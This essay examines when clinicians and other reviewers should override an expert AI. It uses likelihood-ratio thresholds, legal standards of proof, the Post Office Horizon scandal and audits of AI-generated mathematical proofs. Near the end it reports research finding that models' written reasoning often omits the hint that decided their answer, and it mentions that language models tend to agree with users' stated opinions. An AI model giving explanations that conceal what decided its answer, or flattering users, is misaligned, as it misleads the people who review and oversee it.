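A correct AI judgment can still take effect after a reviewer pauses it, but overriding it puts a wrong decision in its place. The choice between accepting the AI's judgment, checking it and replacing it resembles one that doctors face. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) describes a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. She should test only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one she should withhold treatment,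 and above the upper one she should treat without testing.

To apply this to overrides, suppose that either mistake costs 100 units of harm, that a pause costs 10, and that the check always reveals the right answer. If $q$ is the probability that the AI is wrong, the expected costs are:

- $100q$ for letting the judgment stand
- $100(1-q)$ for overriding it
- 10 for pausing

Pausing is best when $q$ is between 10% and 90%. For a system that is right 95% of the time, evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 2.1 justifies a pause, while an immediate override requires a ratio above 171. With the hunch, letting the judgment stand has an expected loss of about 14, so the reviewer should pause. The decisive fact reduces the expected loss from overriding to about 9, so she should override at once.

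Without the option to pause, a ratio above 19 would have justified an override. The option to pause at a small loss therefore also raises the standard for overriding immediately. Evidence with a ratio of 50 makes the AI about 72% likely to be wrong, but a reviewer who can check at a loss of 10 units shouldn't accept a 28% chance of losing 100 by overriding mistakenly.

These results depend on a check that is accurate and does little harm. If the delay from a pause does more than 50 units of harm, as it might during a stroke, pausing is never the best choice in this example. If the check gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the total harm from a pause is 20 units, and the hunch no longer justifies one. A check that couldn't change the decision wastes time, which is why *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* treats a test as useful only if its result is likely to affect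 the patient's care.

Reviewers may not follow these thresholds even if they know them. Tsalatsanis and colleagues argue that anticipated regret shifts the point at which doctors act. A physician who expects to feel worse about harm she caused by overriding than about harm she allowed by deferring will demand more evidence to override. Her anticipated regret may help explain her behaviour, but it isn't a reason for the hospital to raise its threshold, since the patient suffers the same harm either way.

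### When there are more than two answers

Showing that the AI is wrong also shows that the reviewer is right only when there are just two possible answers, because with more than two, both can be wrong. Suppose a new test result leaves the AI's diagnosis with a 30% chance of being correct and the physician's with 20%, while other conditions share the remaining 50%. The AI is probably wrong, but switching to the physician's diagnosis would lower the chance of being right from 30% to 20%.

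Assuming again that all mistakes do equal harm, she should replace the AI's answer with her own only if hers has become more probable. This can take much stronger evidence than showing that the AI is probably wrong. If the AI's answer is 95% likely to be right and five other diagnoses equally share the remaining 5%, each starts at 1%. Her evidence must then be more than 95 times as probable if her diagnosis is right as if the AI's is, rather than 19 times.

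The break-even ratio also rises when some of the reviewer's corrections are wrong. If the reviewer who catches 20 of the AI's 50 errors replaces only half of them with the right answer, she gains 10 correct decisions. Her break-even ratio would then be 38, and at a false-override rate of 2% she would lose 19 correct decisions to gain those 10.

Evidence can also rule out the AI's diagnosis without supporting another. If a reliable test excludes appendicitis, the physician should stop acting on the AI's diagnosis, but the test hasn't shown that the patient has the kidney stone the physician suspected. She has grounds to pause and investigate further, but she has grounds to override the AI with her own diagnosis only if the patient can't wait and that diagnosis is now the best available.

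### Evidence the AI has already used

Suppose an AI finds no clot in a patient's lung, and the physician objects that the patient's oxygen level is low. Low oxygen is more common in people with clots, but if the AI had the same reading, its conclusion may already take it into account. The physician therefore needs to know how often the AI is wrong when it has a low reading and still finds no clot. If it is wrong in 5% of these cases, the same as in its other cases, the reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the physician no further reason to doubt the AI's conclusion. If it is wrong in 20% of them, the AI probably gives low oxygen too little weight, and the physician can count the reading as contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.75.

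"Correlation neglect" is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. If the two use separate evidence, a second flag raises it to 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same feature of the same image, the probability stays near 6.5%.

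A reviewer can make the same mistake with two reasons for overriding. If each has a ratio of 5, multiplying them gives 25, which is enough to override a 95% system. But if both reasons come from the same blurred patch on the scan, their combined ratio is little more than 5. The same problem arises when several experts base their opinions on the same evidence.

Amin and colleagues model what this mistake does to a person's estimates. The human and the AI each average some of the clues from a common pool. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. Each source of information has a precision, which is higher when its errors are smaller: $\tau_0$ for background knowledge, $\tau_H$ for the human's clues and $\tau_A$ for the AI's. The three precisions add up to $P$. If the human treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own, her average squared error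 is

$$\frac{1}{P}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{P^2}.$$

The first term is the error she would have if the two estimates were independent. The second is the error that overlap adds, partly because the AI's estimate gives her less new information and partly because she counts the shared clues twice.

Suppose that $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1, $\tau_A$ is 1.5 and the overlap is 60%. The human's error is 0.50 when she works alone and about 0.43 when she uses the AI's estimate, while the AI's error alone is 0.40. Using the estimate helps her, but she would do better to defer to the AI. Even if she allowed for the overlap perfectly, her error would be only slightly below 0.40.

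In the model, an AI's advice always helps if the overlap is below half. Above half, advice from a weak AI makes the human worse than she was alone. Above 75% (for these values of $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$), the human with advice never outperforms both herself alone and the AI alone, however good the AI is. Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice if AI keeps improving and people keep neglecting correlation. This conclusion depends on that neglect, because a person who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse by seeing the AI's estimate. They leave measuring overlap in real tasks to future work, so a hospital can't yet look up which case applies to its radiologists.

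### When the average doesn't fit the case

All these calculations depend on $a$, and the AI's average accuracy may be the wrong value of $a$ for a particular patient. Suppose that an AI reads 95% of scans correctly overall but only 70% of scans from people who have had lung surgery. For those patients, the required likelihood ratio is 2.3 instead of 19, and the hunch with a ratio of 3 would justify an override. But once the physician has lowered $a$ because of the surgery, she can't count the surgery again as contrary evidence.

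If nobody has measured the AI's accuracy on such patients, their being unusual makes $a$ uncertain but doesn't show that the AI is wrong about them. If $a$ could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, evidence with a ratio of 50 is strong enough throughout that range, while evidence with a ratio of 3 is enough only near the bottom. The uncertainty is a better reason to pause than to override, especially since the physician may also be less accurate with unusual patients.

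An AI's stated confidence in a case doesn't solve this problem, even if the AI is well calibrated. A well-calibrated AI is right in about 95% of the cases to which it assigns 95% confidence, but those include many in which the physician agrees. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) point out in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that its accuracy may be far from 95% in the cases where the physician disagrees. In the example of 100 scans, the AI was right about 90% of all scans but only 67% of those on which the physician disagreed.

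Peng and colleagues prove that it is risky to combine two opinions by their stated probabilities alone. Their result covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two. The rule can safely follow the other party only when that party is certain, because a calibrated party who is certain is always right. They therefore suggest letting one party decide and the other override only obvious errors, which is close to Meehl's view of the broken leg.

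The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that a typical override rule will fail. It also covers only rules based solely on the stated probabilities. A hospital that records who turned out to be right in past disagreements can estimate $a$ for disagreements directly.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who has her own forecast but doesn't know how good the AI is at the task. She wants a way of using its forecast that is sure to help on average, whatever its quality turns out to be within the range she considers plausible. This is easiest if the two tend to err in opposite directions. If they tend to make the same errors, she can be sure of a gain only when

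$$\gamma<\delta\times\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H\mid\theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest plausible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and $\delta$ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, $\theta$. The fraction is the share of the variation in her forecasts, $\phi_H$, that is error. The more errors they share, the better the AI must be, or the worse she must be, before its forecast is sure to help her.

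Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on a set of general forecasting questions and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but no other prompt made either negative.

Overrides also help less when the reviewer and the AI share errors, because the reviewer will seldom have the right answer when the AI is wrong. Forecasters and language models may share so many errors partly because neither can observe the future. A physician who can examine the patient may share fewer errors with an AI that has only the scan.

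## Wording the standard and placing the burden of proof

Few reviewers will calculate a likelihood ratio before they override an AI, so an override rule has to express its threshold in words. It also has to specify who bears the burden of proof, because that decides the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. In that case, the AI's finding stands if the physician had to show that it was wrong, but not if the hospital had to show that it was right.

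### What the usual wordings mean

The table compares five wordings. The last column applies to a system that is right 95% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

| When the reviewer may override | Chance that the AI is wrong | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement | No minimum | None |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | 19 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 60% to 75% | 29 to 57 |
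| Clear and obvious error | Above 50%, with no agreed figure | More than 19 |
| Demonstrated fault | Not stated as a probability | Depends on how often the fault changes the answer |

"Any disagreement" is the easiest wording to apply consistently, because there is nothing to interpret. American appeals courts use a version of it for questions of law, which they are supposed to judge better than the lower courts. If it is used with an expert AI, the reviewer's answer prevails whenever the two differ, even when the reviewer is wrong.

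"More likely than not" is the usual standard in civil trials, and it minimises the number of mistakes. But the phrase doesn't specify what odds the reviewer should start from. A hunch with a likelihood ratio of 3 makes the AI 75% likely to be wrong if she starts from even odds, but only 14% likely if she starts from a 95% track record. A reviewer who forgets the track record could honestly believe her hunch was clear and convincing evidence. Whatever wording a hospital chooses, it should add "after taking the system's track record into account".

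American courts require clear and convincing evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will, for example, but judges don't agree on what that standard means. In 1978 the federal judge Jack Weinstein published estimates from ten judges in his New York district. Eight gave figures between 60% and 75%, one called the standard elusive and unhelpful, and one couldn't put a number on it. For the 95% system, a judge who required 75% would demand twice as much evidence as one who required 60%. Jurors may find such phrases even less useful. In a 1985 experiment by Kagehiro and Stanton, mock jurors' verdicts changed as expected when the standard was given as a percentage, but not when it was given as a legal definition.

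A higher standard of proof prevents more false overrides but leaves more of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. Requiring 75% confidence that the AI is wrong makes sense if overriding a correct judgment does three times as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place. That may be true when a physician wants to dismiss a tumour the AI has flagged, but not when she suspects one it has missed, so the same wording shouldn't govern both cases.

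A "demonstrated fault" standard requires people to show that something went wrong inside the system before they override it. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could have met this standard by finding the software fault, but most of the scores they saw were still right or nearly right, so showing a fault doesn't establish that a particular answer is wrong. The standard also rules out the best reason for overriding an AI, the broken-leg case, in which the system is working properly but lacks a relevant fact that the person knows.

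### Clear error in the appeal courts

Appeal judges regularly review the findings of another expert, the trial judge. In the American federal courts, they may overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous". The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard definition in *United States v. Gypsum Co.* (1948). A finding can be clearly erroneous even though some evidence supports it, if the entire evidence leaves the reviewing court with a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed".

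The government had accused makers of gypsum board of using patent licences to fix prices, and the trial court had found no conspiracy. The Supreme Court reversed that finding, giving little weight to testimony that conflicted with documents written at the time. A reviewer of an AI needs similar evidence, which other people can inspect and which would be hard to explain if the original judgment were right.

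Disagreement alone doesn't justify overriding an expert AI. In the Yellow Cab case of 1949, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trial court does not clearly err when it chooses between two permissible views of the evidence. A physician who merely reads the same ambiguous scan differently from the AI has a second permissible view. One federal appeals court wrote in 1988 that a clearly erroneous decision must be more than probably wrong and must strike the judges as wrong "with the force of a five-week-old, unrefrigerated dead fish".

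The Gypsum test sounds like a very high threshold, but nobody has attached a probability to it, and careful judges apply it differently. In *McAllister v. United States* (1954), a seaman who had caught polio sued the American government for negligence and won at trial, but the appeal court reversed the finding. The Supreme Court said that the appeal court had not departed from the Gypsum test, yet it reached the opposite conclusion using the same test and the same record.

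Appeal courts defer on facts mainly because the trial judge heard the witnesses and they did not. The Supreme Court has added that trial judges have more practice at finding facts, and that repeating their work would take a lot of resources and improve accuracy very little. The last two reasons apply well to an expert AI, but the first often weighs against deferring to the AI, because the physician has seen the patient and the AI may have seen only the scan.

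Another difference is that deference to trial judges rests on their position and experience, because nobody measures how often they are right, whereas deference to an AI can rest on a track record. A trial judge also usually gives reasons that an appeal court can check for gaps. An appeal court normally works from a closed record, whereas a physician can order another test. The Gypsum test is therefore a fair model for a reviewer who has the same evidence as the AI and weighs it differently, but it was not designed for someone who has just learned a decisive new fact.

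### Video review in football

Football uses a similar phrase for decisions that officials must review within a minute or two. A video assistant referee watches replays and may recommend changing important decisions, such as the award of a goal, a penalty or a direct red card. The laws of the game allow a change only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious incident that the referee missed. The assistant is supposed to ask whether the decision was clearly wrong, not whether they would have made the same one.

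Under this rule, most decisions stand. In 2019–20, the English Premier League's first season with video review, officials changed about 110 decisions in 380 matches. Researchers at KU Leuven analysed 2,195 matches in 13 countries, in which video assistants checked between four and five incidents per match. Referees' accuracy on those incidents was 92.1% before review and 98.3% after. So a strict threshold can remove most mistakes, at least where replays make many of them obvious.

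The disputes concern the mistakes that the standard leaves uncorrected. Suppose a video assistant thinks a penalty was probably wrong, at about 60%, but not obviously wrong. Under the rule, he must leave it. Over 100 such penalties, about 60 wrong decisions would stand to protect 40 right ones. Supporters of the rule accept this because constant intervention would slow the game and weaken the referee. But to players and fans, it can look like officials are refusing to correct an error that everyone has just watched on a screen. The Premier League told its officials to emphasise the "referee's call" more from the 2024–25 season, which suggests that the laws alone had not settled how high the threshold should be. A five-member panel reviews the league's major incidents afterwards, and its members sometimes split three to two over whether an error was clear and obvious.

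Football leagues treat a player's position in offside decisions as a matter of fact, so officials will cancel a goal over a few centimetres that no one could have seen at full speed. They defer to the referee on whether a tackle was careless, but not on where a player's foot was. A hospital could make the same distinction. If an AI's report gets the patient's age wrong or names the wrong kidney, the reviewer should simply correct it. She should have to meet a demanding standard only to override the diagnosis.

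The comparison fails in two ways. The video assistant has slow motion and several camera angles that the referee lacked, and so usually has much better evidence than the referee. A physician looking at the same scan as the AI has no such advantage. Football also has reasons to protect a decision because it came first, such as keeping the match flowing. A patient gains nothing from keeping a diagnosis merely because the AI made it first, so the case for protecting it has to rest on the AI's accuracy.

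### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The most serious failure of a burden of proof in this area involved ordinary accounting software. The British Post Office began introducing Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. The Post Office could prosecute them without going through the police or the Crown Prosecution Service, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them.

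Until 2000, the law in England and Wales put the burden of proof on the party relying on a computer's output. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document was admissible only if that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or any malfunction had been harmless. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's recommendation. Courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

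The Post Office had asked for the change in the law. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* reports that its lawyers told the Law Commission in 1995 that the old rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year. Computer Weekly says convictions later rose by 766%, which would mean about 52 a year. The change in the law can't explain all of that rise, because the faulty Horizon system was also producing false shortfalls. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) says that nobody seems to have formally invoked the presumption in the Horizon cases, although it affected them.

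In theory, a defendant such as a subpostmaster needs very little evidence to rebut the presumption that a computer was working correctly. If she shows a credible sign that it may not have been, the burden returns to the prosecution. She doesn't have to prove that the computer was wrong.

She couldn't get one, because the records of Horizon's faults belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu, and a subpostmaster could see little more than the screen in her own branch. When subpostmasters sued as a group, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. They won in December 2019, when the High Court found that computer errors had caused shortfalls that the Post Office had blamed on them.

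A demand for clear evidence is therefore fair only if the challenger can get the evidence. This is partly a matter of justice and partly a matter of how evidence works. If a defendant could inspect the system's logs and found no fault, that would be some evidence that the system was right. But if she can't see the logs, she will find nothing whether the system is right or wrong, so her failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should leave a court about as uncertain as before. Some courts wrongly treated subpostmasters' silence about bugs as evidence for Horizon.

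### Reform by 2026

In May 2024 the UK government introduced legislation to overturn about 900 convictions based on Horizon. The presumption remains in place. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in January 2025, but by September 2026 the government's page for the exercise showed no response.

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69. She argued that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases, because a lone defendant can't look inside the system, according to the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. She withdrew the amendment that day. Hansard records that when the Lords returned to the subject in March, one peer had the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation, and Baroness Kidron asked how someone would contest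 a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it.

Ministers had earlier objected that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence, so changing the burden could impede prosecutors. Kidron replied, as Hansard records, that evidence so pervasive can't be allowed to stay above the law. The objection has some force against simply restoring section 69, which could now cover every text message and email. The 2025 consultation proposed a narrower reform that would cover output generated by software, including AI, but not breathalyser readings or material that a device merely records, such as photographs.

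An earlier Post Office case suggests that section 69 was weaker than its supporters imply. Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture. Flinders, in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, reports that forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that it had caused shortfalls. Patricia Owen, a Capture user, pleaded not guilty to stealing £6,000 but was convicted in 1998, while section 69 was still in force. The Court of Appeal had not decided her case by February 2026. If Capture's output helped to convict her, the formal duty to show that the computer was working did not protect her. Other Capture users must also appeal individually, and they can hardly be expected to have kept their papers for more than 25 years. Software faults can also make evidence unavailable. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining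 access to justice in a digital age* mentions the cover-up of a bug within HM Courts & Tribunals Service that lost evidence, overwrote it or made it seem to be missing.

Section 69 would also fit an expert AI badly because such an AI can be wrong without malfunctioning. Horizon was supposed to add up correctly every time, so a wrong total meant a malfunction. A diagnostic AI that is right 95% of the time is working properly even when it gets the other 5% wrong. Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the consultation, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated, partly because the criminal justice system now uses AI models with uncertain outputs. A court learns very little by asking whether such a model was working. The party relying on the model should have to show how often it is right in cases like the one before the court, and should hand over the inputs the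 model used.

Even disclosure may come to depend on AI. Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* describes Home Office plans for police to use AI to sort and summarise digital material, with national use by 2027. This could help defendants in fraud cases involving millions of documents. But if the software overlooks a document that would expose a fault in another system, the defendant may never learn that the document exists.

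### Whether a clinician must justify departing from the AI

A physician who overrides an AI is in a stronger position than a subpostmaster, because she can examine the patient. People still disagree about whether she should have to justify the override. The argument for requiring this is that the AI is right more often, so a patient who receives the physician's diagnosis instead is entitled to know why. But Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, worry that diagnostic systems will shift the burden of proof onto physicians.

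Kempt and colleagues begin by separating disagreements from simple errors. In one example, a physician copies down the wrong treatment history for a breast-cancer patient and the AI has the right one. In another, the AI misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman with no symptoms. In both cases, the side that made the error should give way. In a third case, the AI detects early cancer, the physician does not, and neither has made an identifiable mistake. Here the physician may feel she has to defend her expertise against a machine that can't take responsibility for being wrong. They call the machine's role "shadow expertise".

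They think physicians may become reluctant to propose rare diseases, since being wrong looks worse when a machine had offered an alternative. Or physicians may wait for the machine's answer and then agree with it, so that no disagreement ever occurs. They also criticise a proposal to have an AI offer an opinion only when its confidence is well above the physician's own success rate. That design would spare her many pointless disagreements, but each remaining one would imply that she is probably wrong.

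Both effects are plausible, and a badly designed rule would encourage them. If physicians must explain themselves in writing only when they disagree with the AI, busy physicians will find it easier to agree. The worry about rare diseases is less convincing as an argument against any burden of proof. Diagnosing a rare disease requires strong evidence because the disease is rare, whether or not an AI disagrees. But fear of blame for a reasonable override that turns out badly should not deter the physician. Kempt and colleagues defend her "prerogative to be wrong", by which they mean that she makes the final decision because only she can be responsible for it.

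However, they still require the physician to give reasons. They argue that rejecting a reasonable AI diagnosis without adequate reasons is as bad as ignoring a colleague's second opinion. They accept that this shifts the burden of justification towards the physician, and say it does so on ethical rather than epistemic grounds. Yet in their conclusion they claim to have avoided shifting it.

The two passages are consistent if we distinguish a duty to give reasons, which Kempt and colleagues impose, from a duty to prove the AI wrong, which they resist. But the distinction between ethical and epistemic grounds can't matter much once the AI is measurably better. Whether a reason is adequate depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong given that reason, and that depends on the track record. "I read the scan differently" might be an adequate reply to an equally good colleague but a poor one to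 a system that is right in two of every three disagreements.

A fair rule can divide the burden of proof according to who has access to the relevant evidence. The hospital chose the system and can measure its performance, so, in line with Berz's proposal, it should have to show that the system performs well on patients like this one. If it can't, the physician owes the AI no special deference. If it can, she should have to point to something about the patient that outweighs the system's record, such as an old image, a test result or a fact missing from the AI's inputs. She shouldn't have to explain how the system went wrong, because she usually can't see inside it, and requiring an explanation would put her in the same position as the subpostmasters.

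## Judging a claim that the AI is wrong

A physician who wants to override an AI because of something about the patient has to know which facts would justify that and how to check them. She can judge the case herself by reading the scan and comparing her answer with the AI's. She can also check the AI's answer for a particular fault, such as being based on another patient's scan.

If she judges the case afresh, she learns only that she disagrees with the AI. In the earlier example of 100 scans, the AI was twice as likely as she was to be right when they disagreed. Checking can give her much stronger evidence, because it doesn't require her to be better than the AI at the task. Someone who can't work out which two numbers multiply to 8,633 can still confirm that 89 and 97 do and that 87 and 99 don't. A whole diagnosis can rarely be tested this cleanly, but parts of it can.

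The checks below begin with the quickest. A reviewer who already has a specific error in hand can start with that.

| Question | What a "yes" usually justifies |
|---|---|
| Was the input wrong? | Correcting it and running the system again |
| Does the reviewer know a relevant fact that the AI lacked? | An override if the fact is decisive, otherwise a pause |
| Is the case unlike those in the AI's tests? | Less reliance on the track record, and often a pause |
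| Can someone show a specific error? | Rejecting a proof, or overriding a diagnosis if the error changes the answer |
| Does an independent method disagree? | A pause, or an override if that method is more accurate |
| Is there only a feeling that something is off? | Another look |

### Wrong inputs

If the AI analysed another patient's scan, its track record is no reason to trust its answer for this patient, and the reviewer should set that answer aside even if she agrees with it. She can usually check the input in a minute by comparing the name, date, units and side of the body with the original record. But a wrong input doesn't show that her own answer is right, and many input errors are too small to matter. An age that is wrong by one year, for example, will rarely change a diagnosis. When she finds an error, she should correct the input and run the system again.

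Reviewers sometimes object to an error that exists only in their copy of the work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined reviews of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August. In an early audit of one proof, auditors found what looked like a reversed condition. The manuscript used a bar over a symbol to show that the condition concerned the probability of failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which changed the meaning to the probability of success. The auditors withdrew the objection because it was plausible only for the altered formula.

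### Missing facts and unfamiliar cases

A decisive fact that the AI lacked is the best reason to override it, but the reviewer can be mistaken about the fact or about what the AI had. A patient who reports a penicillin allergy may once have had a viral rash that was mistaken for an allergic reaction. The AI may also have received the allergy report in an old discharge letter that the reviewer never opened. The reviewer should confirm the fact from a record or a test, then check what the AI received.

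If there is time, she can add the fact and run the system again. If its answer changes to hers, the disagreement is over. If the answer stays the same, she needs to know whether the system can use that kind of fact, since one that accepts only images can't use a patient's history. With a language model, she should state the fact neutrally in a new session, because these models tend to go along with opinions the user has expressed.

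A doctor can check whether a case is unfamiliar to the AI by comparing the patient with the people in the AI's tests, for example by age, condition and the equipment used. Every patient is unusual in some way, so a difference matters only if it could plausibly affect the AI's accuracy, as a metal implant that casts a shadow across the scan could. Even then, the doctor's own record with such patients may be no better than the AI's.

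The relevant track record can be hard to find. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland argues that OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

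OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day, but about half of the results had not been fully verified, so 3 out of 722 is not an error rate. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that a checking tool Liu helped to build found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI manuscripts in one comparison. That isn't an error rate either, because the 11 may not be typical and a mistake may be easy to repair.

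### A gap in a proof

One invalid step is enough to reject a proof that needs it, however often the proof's author has been right before. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew and affected the other two, which depended on it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that it found the problem in an internal audit, whereas Infobae credits experts. The error counts no matter who found it, because anyone who can follow the calculation can check the sign without being a better mathematician than the model.

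A second intuition doesn't have this force. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, called one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" when asked about it, but the quoted reply identifies no faulty step. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt described some of the manuscripts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. That is a reasonable way to decide what to read, but bad writing isn't a mathematical error, and many correct proofs would provoke the same reaction.

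Rejecting a proof is also different from rejecting its theorem, which may still be true. OpenAI's revisions to another 14 manuscripts included repairs to proofs and corrections to claims. A reviewer who finds a gap in a proof can say that the theorem remains unproved, but she needs a counterexample or some other disproof to say that it is false.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate four findings that people often run together:

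- A confirmed error is a false statement, an invalid step, a violated assumption or a counterexample that others can reproduce.
- An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification for someone else to verify it.
- An omission is a missing calculation that a reader can supply without changing the claim.
- Incomplete checking means that the reviewer hasn't looked closely enough to judge.

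Only a confirmed error shows that the AI was wrong. An unresolved gap is a reason to pause, since the proof can't support its conclusion until someone fills the gap. In the August collection, one specialist wanted major revisions to a chapter because its analysis was too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki class this as incomplete checking with possible gaps, because the specialist offered no counterexample. They found no confirmed error in any of the ten main results, but they don't claim that all ten have been fully verified.

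### What a machine check covers

According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results in the October manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. A reviewer who doubts one of these results should check whether the statement proved in Lean is the one in the manuscript. She has little reason to look for an invalid step in the Lean proof.

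A published claim and the Lean version that the computer checks sometimes differ. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding such mismatches, gives an example from OpenAI's October collection. The manuscript requires a two-dimensional geometric object, but the Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. A reader then has to work out whether the computer checked a stronger or weaker claim than the published one.

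Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found similar mismatches in a proof about fluid motion that OpenAI announced in September. The Lean version often has stronger conditions than the written one, and in one lemma it proves a weaker statement. The machine check therefore doesn't cover every step of the written argument, but this doesn't show that the final theorem is false, or even that the Lean proof fails.

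Bastounis and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about the lemma, and its answer matched their view. But they had already said in the prompt which lemma worried them and why, so the match adds little evidence. The useful evidence is the comparison of the two texts, which other mathematicians can repeat.

Human approval doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct either. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people had translated into formal language and reviewed. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. For another 7, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A reviewer should therefore give a report of a specific error the same attention whether it comes from a person or an AI.

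Checking a translation can be much less work than checking a proof. In a Brownian motion project cited in *LeanReviewBench*, the main theorem depended on 227 formal items, and a software tool selected 14 of them for people to check for meaning.

To undermine a conclusion, an error must also lie in a step that the conclusion needs. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) analysed 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that many of their intermediate claims were unnecessary. Removing the intermediate claims made 40% of the proofs shorter, compared with 13% in Lean's main library. If a written proof contains a false claim that nothing else depends on, its author should correct the claim, but the error does not undermine the theorem.

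### What an AI's explanation can show

Whether a proof is valid depends only on its written steps, not on how the model found them. The case for trusting a diagnosis usually depends on the system's track record, and the explanation given with the diagnosis may not describe how the system reached it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what decided their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reviewer shouldn't take detail as a sign of honesty.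 Newer models may do better or worse, and hints in a quiz are an artificial test, but the results show that a convincing explanation can omit what decided the answer.

Suppose an AI diagnoses appendicitis and cites a raised white cell count, but the laboratory report shows a normal one. A physician who notices this has found a specific error, and she should correct it and run the system again. She hasn't shown that the diagnosis is wrong, because the system may have relied on other evidence, such as a scan. To learn how much a false reason should count against a diagnosis, the hospital would have to compare how often the AI is wrong when its explanation contains a false reason with how often it is wrong when the explanation contains none.

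A good explanation can mislead her too. Pozzi and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations may give users a false sense of justification. An explanation is most useful as a list of statements she can check against the record, and it is weak evidence about anything it leaves out.

### Independent methods and shared errors

A blood test that contradicts an AI's reading of a scan is more informative than a second reading of the same scan, because the blood test and the AI's reading are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. Before relying on the blood test, the reviewer should find out how accurate it is, what it measured and whether it addresses the same question as the AI's reading.

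The last point matters even in mathematics. One of OpenAI's August results disproved a conjecture by constructing an infinite family of counterexamples. As Sienicki and Sienicki explain, the mathematician Zhou separately constructed a single pair. Zhou's work confirms that the conjecture would still be false even if OpenAI's proof had a gap, but it doesn't confirm that the infinite family exists.

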